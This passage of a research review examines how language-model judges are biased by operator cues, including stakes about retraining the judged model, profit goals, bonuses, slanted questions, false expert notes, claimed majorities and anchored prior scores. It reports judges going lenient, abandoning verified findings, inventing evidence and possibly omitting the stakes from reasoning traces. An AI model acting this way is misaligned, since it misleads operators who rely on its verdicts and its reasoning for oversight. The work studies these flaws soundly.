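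Some reasons for the null results in surveys don't apply to a model. Survey respondents may skip the instructions, but a model processes the whole prompt, including the operator's sentence, which states the preferred verdict directly. Other differences favour the model, which has no experimenter in the room whose manner might reveal the hoped-for result and no record as a good subject to protect. Studies of people can't settle which set of differences matters more.

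Another difference is that the assessors in the clinical trials worked separately, so when their verdicts were added up, those who leaned towards the new treatment were partly offset by others who leaned against it. If a firm sends all 1,000 claims to one model with one system prompt, any bias in the model's judgments can push the verdict in the same direction on every close claim.

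## Experiments that add a consequence, a reward or a slanted question

Operators who prefer a verdict usually imply it rather than write "we are hoping for rejections" into a system prompt. A refund firm might mention that rising payouts threaten a department, make protecting its margins the model's goal, or ask "Is this claim fraudulent?" instead of "Is this claim genuine?" To conform, a model would first have to infer which verdict the firm wants, as Orne's participants inferred from the panic button what the experimenter hoped to see.

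### Telling a judge what its verdicts will cause

In April 2026, researchers published an experiment on what they call "stakes signaling", which means telling a judge model how its verdicts will affect the model it is judging. They took 1,520 fixed responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. Each response was correct and safe, incorrect, a refusal, or "jailbroken", meaning that a model had given in to a harmful request. The judge had to call each response safe or unsafe, score it from 1 to 5 and give a one-sentence reason.

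Only the system prompt changed. The neutral version was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three kept that sentence and added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". According to the first, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. According to the second, they would be permanently removed from use. According to the third, models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users. The researchers ran all four versions on Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They collected 1,520 verdicts per version from each model, or 18,240 in total.

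The researchers had predicted that the promise of wide deployment would make judges stricter, presumably because passing a bad model would do more damage. Instead, they report that judges were more lenient under all three prompts, with the share of "unsafe" verdicts falling by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points. Their headline result comes from the deployment prompt. The R1 imitation judged 33.1% of the incorrect HarmBench responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment prompt, a drop of 9.8 points, or about 15 responses in every 150.

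This "deployment paradox" is hard to explain if a judge simply guesses what the operator hopes for and supplies it. A warning that low scores will get a model retired gives the judge a reason to be lenient, while a warning that high scores will release it to millions of people gives a reason for caution, so the two should move scores in opposite directions. The idea could still hold if judges assume that any company hopes to release its models, but the prompts don't rule out an operator who is running a safety audit and hopes to catch the bad ones. The researchers suggest, without testing either explanation, that judges may avoid conflict whenever a verdict has consequences, or that training on human feedback may have made them generally lenient under evaluation.

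The study has no placebo sentence, so the presence of added text could also explain the results. The neutral prompt is six words long, and each of the others adds 25 to 29 words, a heading in capitals and some official language about monitoring, audits or deployment. If any such paragraph makes a judge slightly less likely to answer "unsafe", all three prompts will shift verdicts the same way and there is no paradox to explain. Wording can have effects of that size without expressing a preference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not, and found that detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 points. Detailed grading instructions may tell the judge more about the standard to apply, however, so they are not a placebo. A fair placebo here would keep the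 heading and the sentence about safety monitoring, then add that the results will appear in a monthly report.

### A recount of the 72 comparisons

The main statistical argument for leniency rests on 72 comparisons across three judges, four kinds of response, three added paragraphs and two benchmarks (HarmBench and WildGuard). The researchers report that 58 of the 72 went in the lenient direction, which would almost never happen if each were a coin toss. But their count includes comparisons in which nothing changed, and the figures in the study's own appendix give a different result.

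| | Fewer "unsafe" verdicts | No change | More "unsafe" verdicts | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 | −1.6 |

By this count, 56 comparisons are at or below zero, two fewer than the researchers report. Of these, 46 are lenient and 10 are ties. Without the ties, 46 of 62 comparisons are lenient, which is still well above half. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each neutral run is the baseline for three of them. If a judge happened to be harsh in a neutral run, all three added paragraphs would look lenient.

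Nearly all the consistency comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard the split is 16 to 13, and DeepSeek-V3 supplies ten of the 16. This difference is not visible in the reported averages. For Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers report shifts of −2.5, −3.0 and −2.7 points for retraining, removal and deployment as averages over both benchmarks, but these figures match the averages for HarmBench alone. On WildGuard, the same judge's shifts are between −0.2 and +0.8. When the appendix figures are averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts for all nine combinations of judge and paragraph are still negative, but they range from −0.3 to −2.6 points instead of from −2.2 to −3.5. The deployment paradox shrinks most, from an average of −3.0 points to −1.2, and on WildGuard alone the promise of deployment made judges very slightly stricter.

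The 72 comparisons also leave out MT-Bench, where judges became harsher on some responses and more lenient on others. All three judges became harsher on refusals under all three paragraphs, by as much as 11.3 points in DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3's "unsafe" rate for incorrect answers fell by 12.5 points under the promise of deployment, a bigger shift than the headline one. The R1 imitation's figures for this benchmark are too incomplete to rely on. They cover between 9 and 13 of the 80 responses, even though the researchers report a usable verdict in every case. On WildGuard, too, up to 21 of its 150 verdicts are missing from a comparison, so some of its shifts may compare slightly different sets of responses.

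Random variation between runs is another problem. A total of 18,240 verdicts allows for only one run of each prompt, so nobody knows how much a second neutral run would have differed from the first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an identical evaluation and found that 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed, while the overall score moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points. That evaluation compared pairs of answers from two closely matched models, so a judge sorting responses into safe and unsafe may well be more consistent. Still, an average shift of 1.6 points isn't far above that range.

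After the recount, the average shift was still largest for incorrect responses, at −3.6 points, compared with −1.5 for jailbroken responses, −0.9 for correct ones and −0.3 for refusals. The judges were most divided on the incorrect responses, so a lower readiness to answer "unsafe" should show up there first, as it did with Dror's ambiguous fingerprints. The leniency also presumably reduced false alarms, since Qwen2.5-72B called 10.0% of the correct HarmBench responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 7.3% under each of the other prompts.

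The study is evidence of a small lenient shift on one benchmark, but it can't establish the cause. It is also weak evidence about current models. All three judges are open-weight models dating from September 2024 to January 2025, and they represent only two model lines because the R1 imitation is built on a Qwen model.

### Reasoning that leaves out the stakes

The study's most worrying claim is that the stakes influence the judge without appearing in its written reasoning, so an operator who reads the traces will never catch the bias. The researchers searched the traces behind 4,560 judgments by the R1 imitation for words that would show it was thinking about the consequences, such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my score", and found none.

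If this finding is right, it matters a good deal, because reading the traces is the obvious way to check a judge. But a keyword search would miss a judge that wrote "given how important this audit is". The complete absence of matches is also odd, because the list includes "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, whatever the system prompt says. The search may not have been working properly. Also, most verdicts did not change when the researchers added the stakes, and for those verdicts one would hope to see traces that don't mention the stakes.

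Reasoning traces look quite different when the operator states a goal. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight reasoning models to review documents for a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. Each document contained a possible safety problem and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. Some prompts named no objective, while others made profitability the model's "primary objective" and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones.

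Across 3,600 trials, the profit objective raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 points, and recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more dismissive, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model hardly changed. Nearly every trace acknowledged the risk with or without the objective, but the models used financial arguments differently. The share of traces that used one to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, and the share that used one to support telling the board fell from 56.0% to 46.1%.

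This doesn't refute the claim about hidden stakes, because the models and tasks differ, and So used a language model rather than a keyword search to classify the traces. The profit objective is also part of the job the operator assigned, so a model has good reason to discuss it. A model can more easily leave out a remark about what happens to another model after the evaluation.

Models that are assigned a job may just be following a legitimate instruction. To address this objection, So ran a second experiment comparing several objectives on four models. A safety objective as forceful as the profit one changed dismissals by only 0.6 points, though a model that merely followed instructions should have become more cautious. Growth and efficiency each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, profit by 8.3, "sound business judgment" by 7.2 and "reasonable diligence" by 6.1, although the diligence result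 fell just short of statistical significance. In the paper, So counts all of these objectives as serving profit, but reasonable diligence hardly requires overlooking a rising number of injuries. Perhaps any added objective makes these models about six points more dismissive, and the safety objective also makes them more cautious, which cancels out the increase. Testing a paragraph of similar length with no objective in it would settle the matter, but this study also lacks that control.

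### A threat, a deadline and a bonus

An operator can also make the consequence fall on the judge itself. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on three models then in commercial use: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models read a short text about a person and labelled the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They had to rely only on what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise.

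The texts used the names of 995 famous people or, for comparison, invented names matched to them. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Crow is a singer, but that isn't in the text, so the correct label for occupation is "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation for 17.0% of the famous names and never for the invented ones. The other two models always answered "cannot determine".

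Wang and Song then repeated the task with one of three short additions to the instructions. The first was a threat that labels would be checked against experts' labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project. The second, which pressed for speed, mentioned thousands of items and ended "Work as fast as you can and do not deliberate." The third offered a bonus for every label that named a specific category instead of "cannot determine". The table gives the percentage of famous names for which GPT-5.6 Luna added a fact from memory that wasn't in the text, minus the same percentage for invented names.

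| | Standard instructions | Speed | Threat | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points and the bonus added 12.4. Wang and Song first found both increases while exploring the data from 300 of the names. They then fixed their predictions and analysis, and found the same effects in the remaining 695.

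Of the experiments in this group, the bonus comes closest to a stated hope. The model learns which kind of answer earns the bonus but not which occupation to choose, and the rule about using only the text still applies. The threat is harder to interpret because it calls for accuracy, and a model might reasonably suppose that the experts know who Sheryl Crow is. If so, the threat changed what the model took to be the right answer, and the 8.7 points reflect a misunderstanding of the task as much as any wish to please. Under both the threat and the bonus, more than 97% of the specific labels matched the famous person's real attributes, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have revealed almost no errors.

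The speed version can serve as an imperfect substitute for the missing placebo. It is about as long as the others and doesn't indicate which labels are welcome, but it discourages careful thought. It raised remembered occupations by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 5.8). Subtracting this leaves roughly 5.7 points for the threat and 9.4 for the bonus, so most of the bonus effect probably comes from the preference it conveys.

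Incentives affected the models' answers only when the text gave no evidence of the person's occupation. When the text described someone with a famous name as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models gave the famous person's occupation in more than 0.1% of cases, whatever the incentive. Hiding the name also removed the problem. A model judging a refund claim may therefore resist a cue when it has the courier's photograph, even if the same cue would sway it on a claim with no evidence either way.

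On texts that were silent about occupation, age and country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed within 0.1 points of zero under every incentive, and Wang and Song describe them as completely immune. But Claude's gender labels did change with the incentive. A first name hints at gender, so all three models sometimes guessed it when they should have abstained. GPT-5.6 Luna abstained correctly 67.7% of the time under the standard instructions and 51.2% when offered a bonus for not abstaining. Claude abstained 86.3% of the time under the standard instructions, 81.0% under the threat and 92.9% with the bonus. With about 4,900 names in each condition, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude was more careful when offered the bonus, which resembles how Orne expected participants to behave when they can see exactly what the researcher wants.

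### Asking whether something is present or absent

A question can slant the answer without mentioning any consequence. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judge models two opposite questions about each item, such as "is the following TEXT toxic?" and "is the following TEXT non-toxic?" A consistent judge answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The judges checked 1,000 answers for truth, 1,000 comments for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 responses that might help someone do something prohibited.

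Every judge contradicted itself on some items. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least, on an average of 5.7% of items over the four tasks, and GPT-5 was almost the same at 5.8%. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models averaged about 8%. Small models did far worse. A one-billion-parameter Llama contradicted itself on 66% of items, more than it would have by tossing a coin. Larger models weren't always more consistent, though. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model did worse than its 7-billion one, largely because it contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items. Unlike the stakes study, this one includes a check for noise. Three identical runs of GPT-5-mini disagreed on only 0.8% of items, so most of its contradictions come from the wording.

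A judge can contradict itself by answering "yes" twice or "no" twice. Hwang and colleagues measure a model's lean by how far its overall share of "yes" answers departs from one half, which works out as

lean towards "yes" = ½ × (share of items answered "yes" twice − share answered "no" twice)

The Llama models all leaned towards "yes", by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and the four OpenAI models all leaned towards "no", by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The Qwen models were mixed. These numbers are small because consistent items contribute nothing to them. Combined with the contradiction rates, they show that about four in five of GPT-5's contradictions were double "no" and about four in five of Llama 3.3 70B's were double "yes".

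In one case, GPT-5 answered "no" to two opposite questions about a response that described setting up a fake charity. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance for stealing from a charity, it answered that the description was too vague. Asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, it answered that the description was specific enough to be useful. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

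The OpenAI models answer "no" too often. Models that took the wording of a question as a hint about the hoped-for answer, and went along with it, should instead answer "yes" too often, as people do in surveys. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a tendency towards "no" in a larger test of five models on roughly 38,000 questions about legal texts. When Braun replaced a choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question in English, all five models moved towards the label that "no" stood for. Four of the five also said "no" more often when Braun asked whether they *disagreed*, even though "no" then meant the opposite. This looks like a preference for a word, of the kind that Dong and colleagues found in several of their models, and it has no consistent connection with what the questioner wants. German and Polish questions produced no clear pattern. *Benchmarking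 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no".

The effect of asking "Should we reject this claim?" therefore depends on which model the refund firm uses. A model that tends to answer "no" will reject fewer claims when the firm asks about rejection and approve fewer when it asks about approval. The wording of the question could badly bias the firm's results even if the firm has no preferred outcome.

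Questions that suggest one of several answers have a more predictable effect. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models multiple-choice questions about law, finance and medicine. The models answered neutral questions correctly 55% to 62% of the time. When the question named one of the options, as in "Is this a consumer question?", Mistral 7B was right 87.9% of the time if the named option was correct and 27.5% if it was wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. Within each family, larger models resisted wrong suggestions better. None of the models could reason before answering, so the gap might be smaller in ordinary use. A named option may also be weak evidence for that answer, because people who ask whether something is a consumer matter often have some reason to think so.

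### How plainly each design conveys a hope

The experiments differ in how much they tell a judge about the answer the operator wants. The table puts the clearest cue first.

| Added or changed text | What a judge could infer about the wanted answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for specific labels | The operator wants a definite label, whatever it is | +12.4 points in one model, about zero in two |
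| Profit as the primary objective | Raising an alarm costs money, so fewer alarms may be welcome | +6.8 points on average in eight models |
| Threat to remove inaccurate annotators | The operator wants accuracy, by a standard it doesn't explain | +8.7 points in one model, about zero in two |
| Retraining, removal or deployment of the judged model | Something depends on the score, but the operator could want either result | −2.2, −1.3 and −1.2 points in three models, after the recount |
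| "Toxic?" or "non-toxic?" | Nothing | 5.7% to 8.0% of items contradictory in the OpenAI models and the largest open ones |

Clearer cues seem to go with larger effects, but the rows come from different models doing different tasks, and the last row counts contradictions instead of a shift in one direction. Only comparisons within a single study are fair. GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered occupations and ages rose more as the cue became clearer, least with the speed version, more with the threat and most with the bonus. For countries, though, the threat had the larger effect. Orne suspected that subtle cues would influence people more than obvious ones. This model's results give his suspicion little support, although Claude's response to the bonus fits it.

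Even an openly stated leaning has varying effects. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, told 17 open models to be strict graders, an instruction more than a hint. On one computer science exam, this made 14 of them too inaccurate to use, and three stopped grading altogether. On a second exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better, because those seven had been marking too generously without it. The number of errors a cue causes therefore depends partly on how strict the judge already was.

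## Experiments that tell the judge what someone else concluded

A refund claim has usually been assessed before it reaches a judge model. A clerk may have marked it "looks suspicious", or a cheaper model may have rejected it. Such a remark reports a conclusion rather than a hope, so it may be evidence. But it also reveals which verdict others expect, and if it is wrong, the judge has to choose between the remark and its own findings. Brown and colleagues tested this with tool-using judges, which can check the facts themselves.

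### A false note from an expert

The judges assessed work by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. The five datasets covered database changes, file handling, web research, command-line jobs and software repairs. For each item, the judge received the full record of the agent's actions, had tools to investigate it, and gave one verdict on whether the agent had completed the task. Each dataset's automatic checks supplied the correct answer.

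The experiment had an uncued arm, which used a neutral prompt, and a cued arm, which added one sentence to the system prompt. In both arms, the verdict on each item was the majority of three runs. If the judge had passed the work in the uncued arm, the added sentence said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and had determined with confidence that the agent "left some of the task's requirements UNMET". If the judge had failed the work, the sentence said the expert had approved it. The sentence therefore always contradicted the judge's uncued verdict, and it was false whenever that verdict was right.

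The table gives each judge's harmful flip rate, in percent.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48 | 26 | 77 | 48 |
| Files | 40 | 10 | 57 | 29 |
| Web research | 36 | 27 | 14 | 6 |
| Command line | 39 | 18 | 33 | 14 |
| Software repairs | 37 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| All items together | 38 | 11 | 24 | 28 |

The study's headline figure, that the note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts, matches Opus's average across the five datasets, but some individual results are higher. On database tasks, Qwen3 reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts. Without the note, the four judges had similar accuracy, from 70.5% to 76.3%. Opus was the most accurate, so a more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to sway. Sonnet's 3% on software repairs may make it look more resistant than it is, because Sonnet 4.6 also produced the work being judged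 in that dataset and the command-line one, and models tend to favour their own output.

These rates measure how easily a false note sways a judge, not how much harm an ordinary reviewer would do. The note always contradicted the judge, which was right about three times in four, so the "expert" was wrong about three times in four. Real reviewers are wrong less often. However, the judges had no way of knowing how often the expert was wrong, and the note included no information about what the expert had seen.

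### What made the note work

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a more sensitive task. It examined failed attempts at database, file and software tasks and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. The note named every kind. The researchers then measured the share of kinds unmarked without the note that the model marked with it. For example, if it marked two of seven without the note and four with it, it had added two of a possible five, or 40%.

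| What varied | Version of the note | Share of unmarked errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat them as present | 46% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | None | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language model judge | 38% |
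| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Place | System prompt | 77% |
| | User's message at the end | 66% |
| | One line at the end of the agent's record | 43% |

An assertion influenced the judge far more than a request to check. Confident wording and attribution to a human expert increased the effect, but a flat, unattributed claim still produced most of it. Scattering 25 copies of the note through the agent's record had no more effect than one copy. Some of the added marks may have been correct, since every attempt had failed and this task has no answer key.

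A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length. This control, which the experiments on stakes and profit lacked, shows that the judge responds to a claim about the work and that mentioning an authority isn't enough. "We are hoping to see most of these claims rejected" makes no claim about any parcel, so it would probably have less effect than an expert's finding. But an operator's hope usually appears in the system prompt, where the note was most effective, and that could strengthen its effect. Both inferences rest on a single model.

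To compare notes that falsely reported failure with notes that falsely reported success, the researchers returned to all four judges and the simple pass-or-fail verdict. False reports of failure did more damage on four of the five datasets. In web research, they overturned 53% of correct passes, while false reports of success overturned 14% of correct fails. On command-line tasks, the figures were 28% and 5%. Software repairs showed the opposite pattern, with 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that it is hard to persuade a judge to disregard a passing test, and that the models may have been trained on this popular benchmark.

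Judges should also be easier to sway toward failing work than passing it for a simpler reason. Work must meet every requirement to pass, but one doubtful point is enough to fail it, so a judge looking for a reason to agree with a critic will usually find one. The same is true of refund claims. If the pattern carries over, remarks that a claim looks bad will cause more wrongful denials than remarks that a claim looks good will cause wrongful approvals.

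A much weaker note, in which an unnamed person admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought that the agent "might not have fully completed the task", also changed verdicts. Averaged over judges and datasets, it overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Counted over all items, the figures are 8% and 26%. Some of that 8% is probably noise, because three of the four judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the study did not repeat the uncued condition to measure how often a majority of three changes by itself. Noise is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two notes, since it should affect both equally.

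### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues then asked why verdicts had changed. A panel of three models compared each flipped run with the same judge's uncued run and assigned the flip to one of three types of failure.

In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Both the cued and the uncued judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct. The uncued judge passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. The cued judge tried to "reconcile" its findings with the expert's claim, so it checked again. It found nothing wrong but still failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

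A cued judge can invent evidence. One confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test must look elsewhere, although its own check showed that this was the folder being assessed. A cued judge can also stop checking too early. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead built a 12-row table and analysed that. The uncued judge counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100. The judge that was told that an expert had called the work complete looked no further than the small table and scored it 95.

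Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet, while stopping early accounted for only 11% of the flips by these two judges. The flips by Qwen3 and GPT-OSS were split more evenly among the three kinds of failure, and across all four judges, stopping early accounted for 23%. The panel found invented evidence most often when the judge had to say whether the task had succeeded, where it appeared in 33% of flips. On looser questions, such as how robust a piece of code was, a judge could agree with the expert just by weighing the same facts differently.

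The panel overestimated how many flips were due to invention. Three people classified 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers, and by majority they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% (nine flips) to invention. The panel had attributed 26 of the same 97 to invention. This correction strengthens the main finding that the judges mostly had the right evidence and didn't act on it.

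Longer runs went with fewer harmful flips for the two open-weight judges (correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen3) but with more for the two Claude judges (+0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet). This doesn't show that extra checking does harm, because the researchers recorded the number of steps but did not control it. Hard cases probably need more steps and also leave more room for doubt. A judge that notices a conflict with an expert may also keep checking because of the conflict, as the one with the 200 records did. Still, the result counts against the idea that telling a judge to look harder would be enough to make it resist the note.

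### When deference is reasonable

People defer to experts all the time, and often they should. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far a contrary opinion ought to move a judge. Suppose that a case has two possible verdicts, that the expert is right with probability r whichever verdict is correct, and that the expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's. When the expert disagrees,

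odds that the judge is right, after = odds before × (1 − r) ÷ r

If an expert is right 80% of the time (r = 0.8), their disagreement multiplies the judge's odds by (1 − r) ÷ r, or one quarter. A judge that is 90% sure of its verdict starts with odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, so it should keep its verdict but be less confident. A judge that is only 75% sure starts at 3 to 1 and ends at 0.75 to 1, or about 43%, so it should switch. In general, the judge should switch only if the expert's reliability exceeds the judge's initial confidence.

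In the third case, the judge has verified the facts. If it has counted the 200 records and is 99% sure of a pass, disagreement from the same expert should lower its confidence only to about 96%. The judge in the experiment went from 99% sure of a pass to 70% sure of a fail. For Bayes' rule to justify that change, the expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. A model's stated confidence is a rough guide at best, but the judge's confidence changed much more than the expert's opinion warranted.

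The best defence of a judge that defers to an expert is that the expert may know about a requirement the judge has missed. That is a good reason to check again. But if the judge checks again and finds nothing, the expert's unexplained verdict should count for less than it did at first. Deferring at that point is conformity, even though deferring before the second check might have been sensible.

When shown the note, all four judges flipped their wrong verdicts more often than their correct ones. Opus flipped 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its correct ones, and Sonnet flipped 33% and 11%. In about a third of the helpful flips, the note led the judge to run a decisive check that it had skipped. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked access to the list. The uncued judge assumed the claim was true, while the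 cued judge found an archived copy of the list that did not include the film. Remedies for the bias can do harm by preventing such corrections. Each of the four that Brown and colleagues tried removed some helpful flips and left some of the bias in place.

Models take a source's stated reliability into account. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that they could answer, then added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record on past questions. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on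 medical exam questions, where a wrong endorsement lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 2 to 36 points, depending on the endorser's seniority.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is largely ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight, not an attempt to win the user's approval. In one condition that supports this, they told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's false belief about as often as before. A refund firm therefore can't count on leaving its judge's verdicts unread to keep them unbiased.

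If updating on evidence and sycophancy are the same process, reducing one without the other will be hard. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus look like a much better judge. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, although half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. In a related result, *BASIL* (2025), which measures sycophancy as a departure from the Bayesian answer, found that sycophancy added to the errors of models that were already overreacting to evidence and usually reduced the errors of models that were underreacting.

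A model can follow better sources more often and still give sources the wrong weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with Bayes' rule. On questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect. A suggestion from a source that is never right should make that answer less likely. But both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in each case. They did respond to the wording, since "the answer is not (X)" moved them away from X.

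In the same study, a suggestion from a given source multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant factor on average, regardless of the model's initial odds. Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds by a factor, so the models applied the right kind of update, but by the wrong amount. A professor's suggestion had the largest effect, while suggestions from a friend and a dog had nearly identical effects.

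An operator can't solve the problem with a fixed list of sources to trust. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more competent a model was on a question, the more reliable a source had to be for its advice to help, as the formula above implies. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the nine models tested. A refund judge should therefore give a clerk's opinion substantial weight when a claim has no photograph, and very little when the photograph is decisive.

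### A claimed majority, with judges from 2024 and 2026

The study of expert notes did not use the newest models as judges, and later ones may resist better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October 2026, allows a comparison on identical prompts. Most of its bias tests concern features such as length or tone, but one signals a preferred answer. After two responses to a question, the prompt adds a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". The sentence always favoured the response rated worse in the dataset. The table gives the changed verdicts in excess of chance.

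| Judge | Changed verdicts per 100, beyond chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 15 | 11 to 18 |
| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 5 | 4 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 6 | 4 to 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 6 | 3 to 9 |

All five newer judges did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but as a group they did no better than GPT-4o. With only two older models, the comparison can't establish a trend. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claimed majority in one explanation, writing that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy", yet such claims still changed about 6% of its verdicts. The size of the claimed majority made little difference to the newer judges. Their median rate of unchanged verdicts fell from 93% when the prompt claimed a 60% majority to 89% when it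 claimed 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 86% to 75%.

The same study covers eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Telling these models what a majority had supposedly concluded changed between 3 and 27 of every 100 verdicts, depending on the model. Two of the most affected, Perplexity Decider (26) and Clef (27), are adaptations of Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6. Either the adaptation or the way the models were asked made them more suggestible, but the study's results don't show which. One possible cause is that the adapted models don't write an explanation.

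As the human experiments suggested, the cues also swayed these models more easily on close calls. Excluding two tests that overturned even confident verdicts, the cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that the models had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. A firm could use these probabilities to decide which refund claims need a second look.

These effects are far smaller than those of the expert's note, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. An anonymous majority is a weaker source than an expert who has reviewed the work being judged. The judges in the newer study also compared two short texts and had no investigation to abandon.

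### Earlier scores as anchors

Sometimes the judge sees the earlier conclusion only as a number. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge models for this effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Each judge scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and listed a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

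Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, although the texts were unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable effect.

On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when it saw an earlier score, but the value of that earlier score mattered less than one might expect. The new score almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to being told that someone had already rejected the text, which would make this more like the effect of the expert's note than like classical anchoring. On a summarisation task, though, its scores did rise with the earlier score. The experiment also lacks a version with an irrelevant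 number in the same place, so it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the other added lines.

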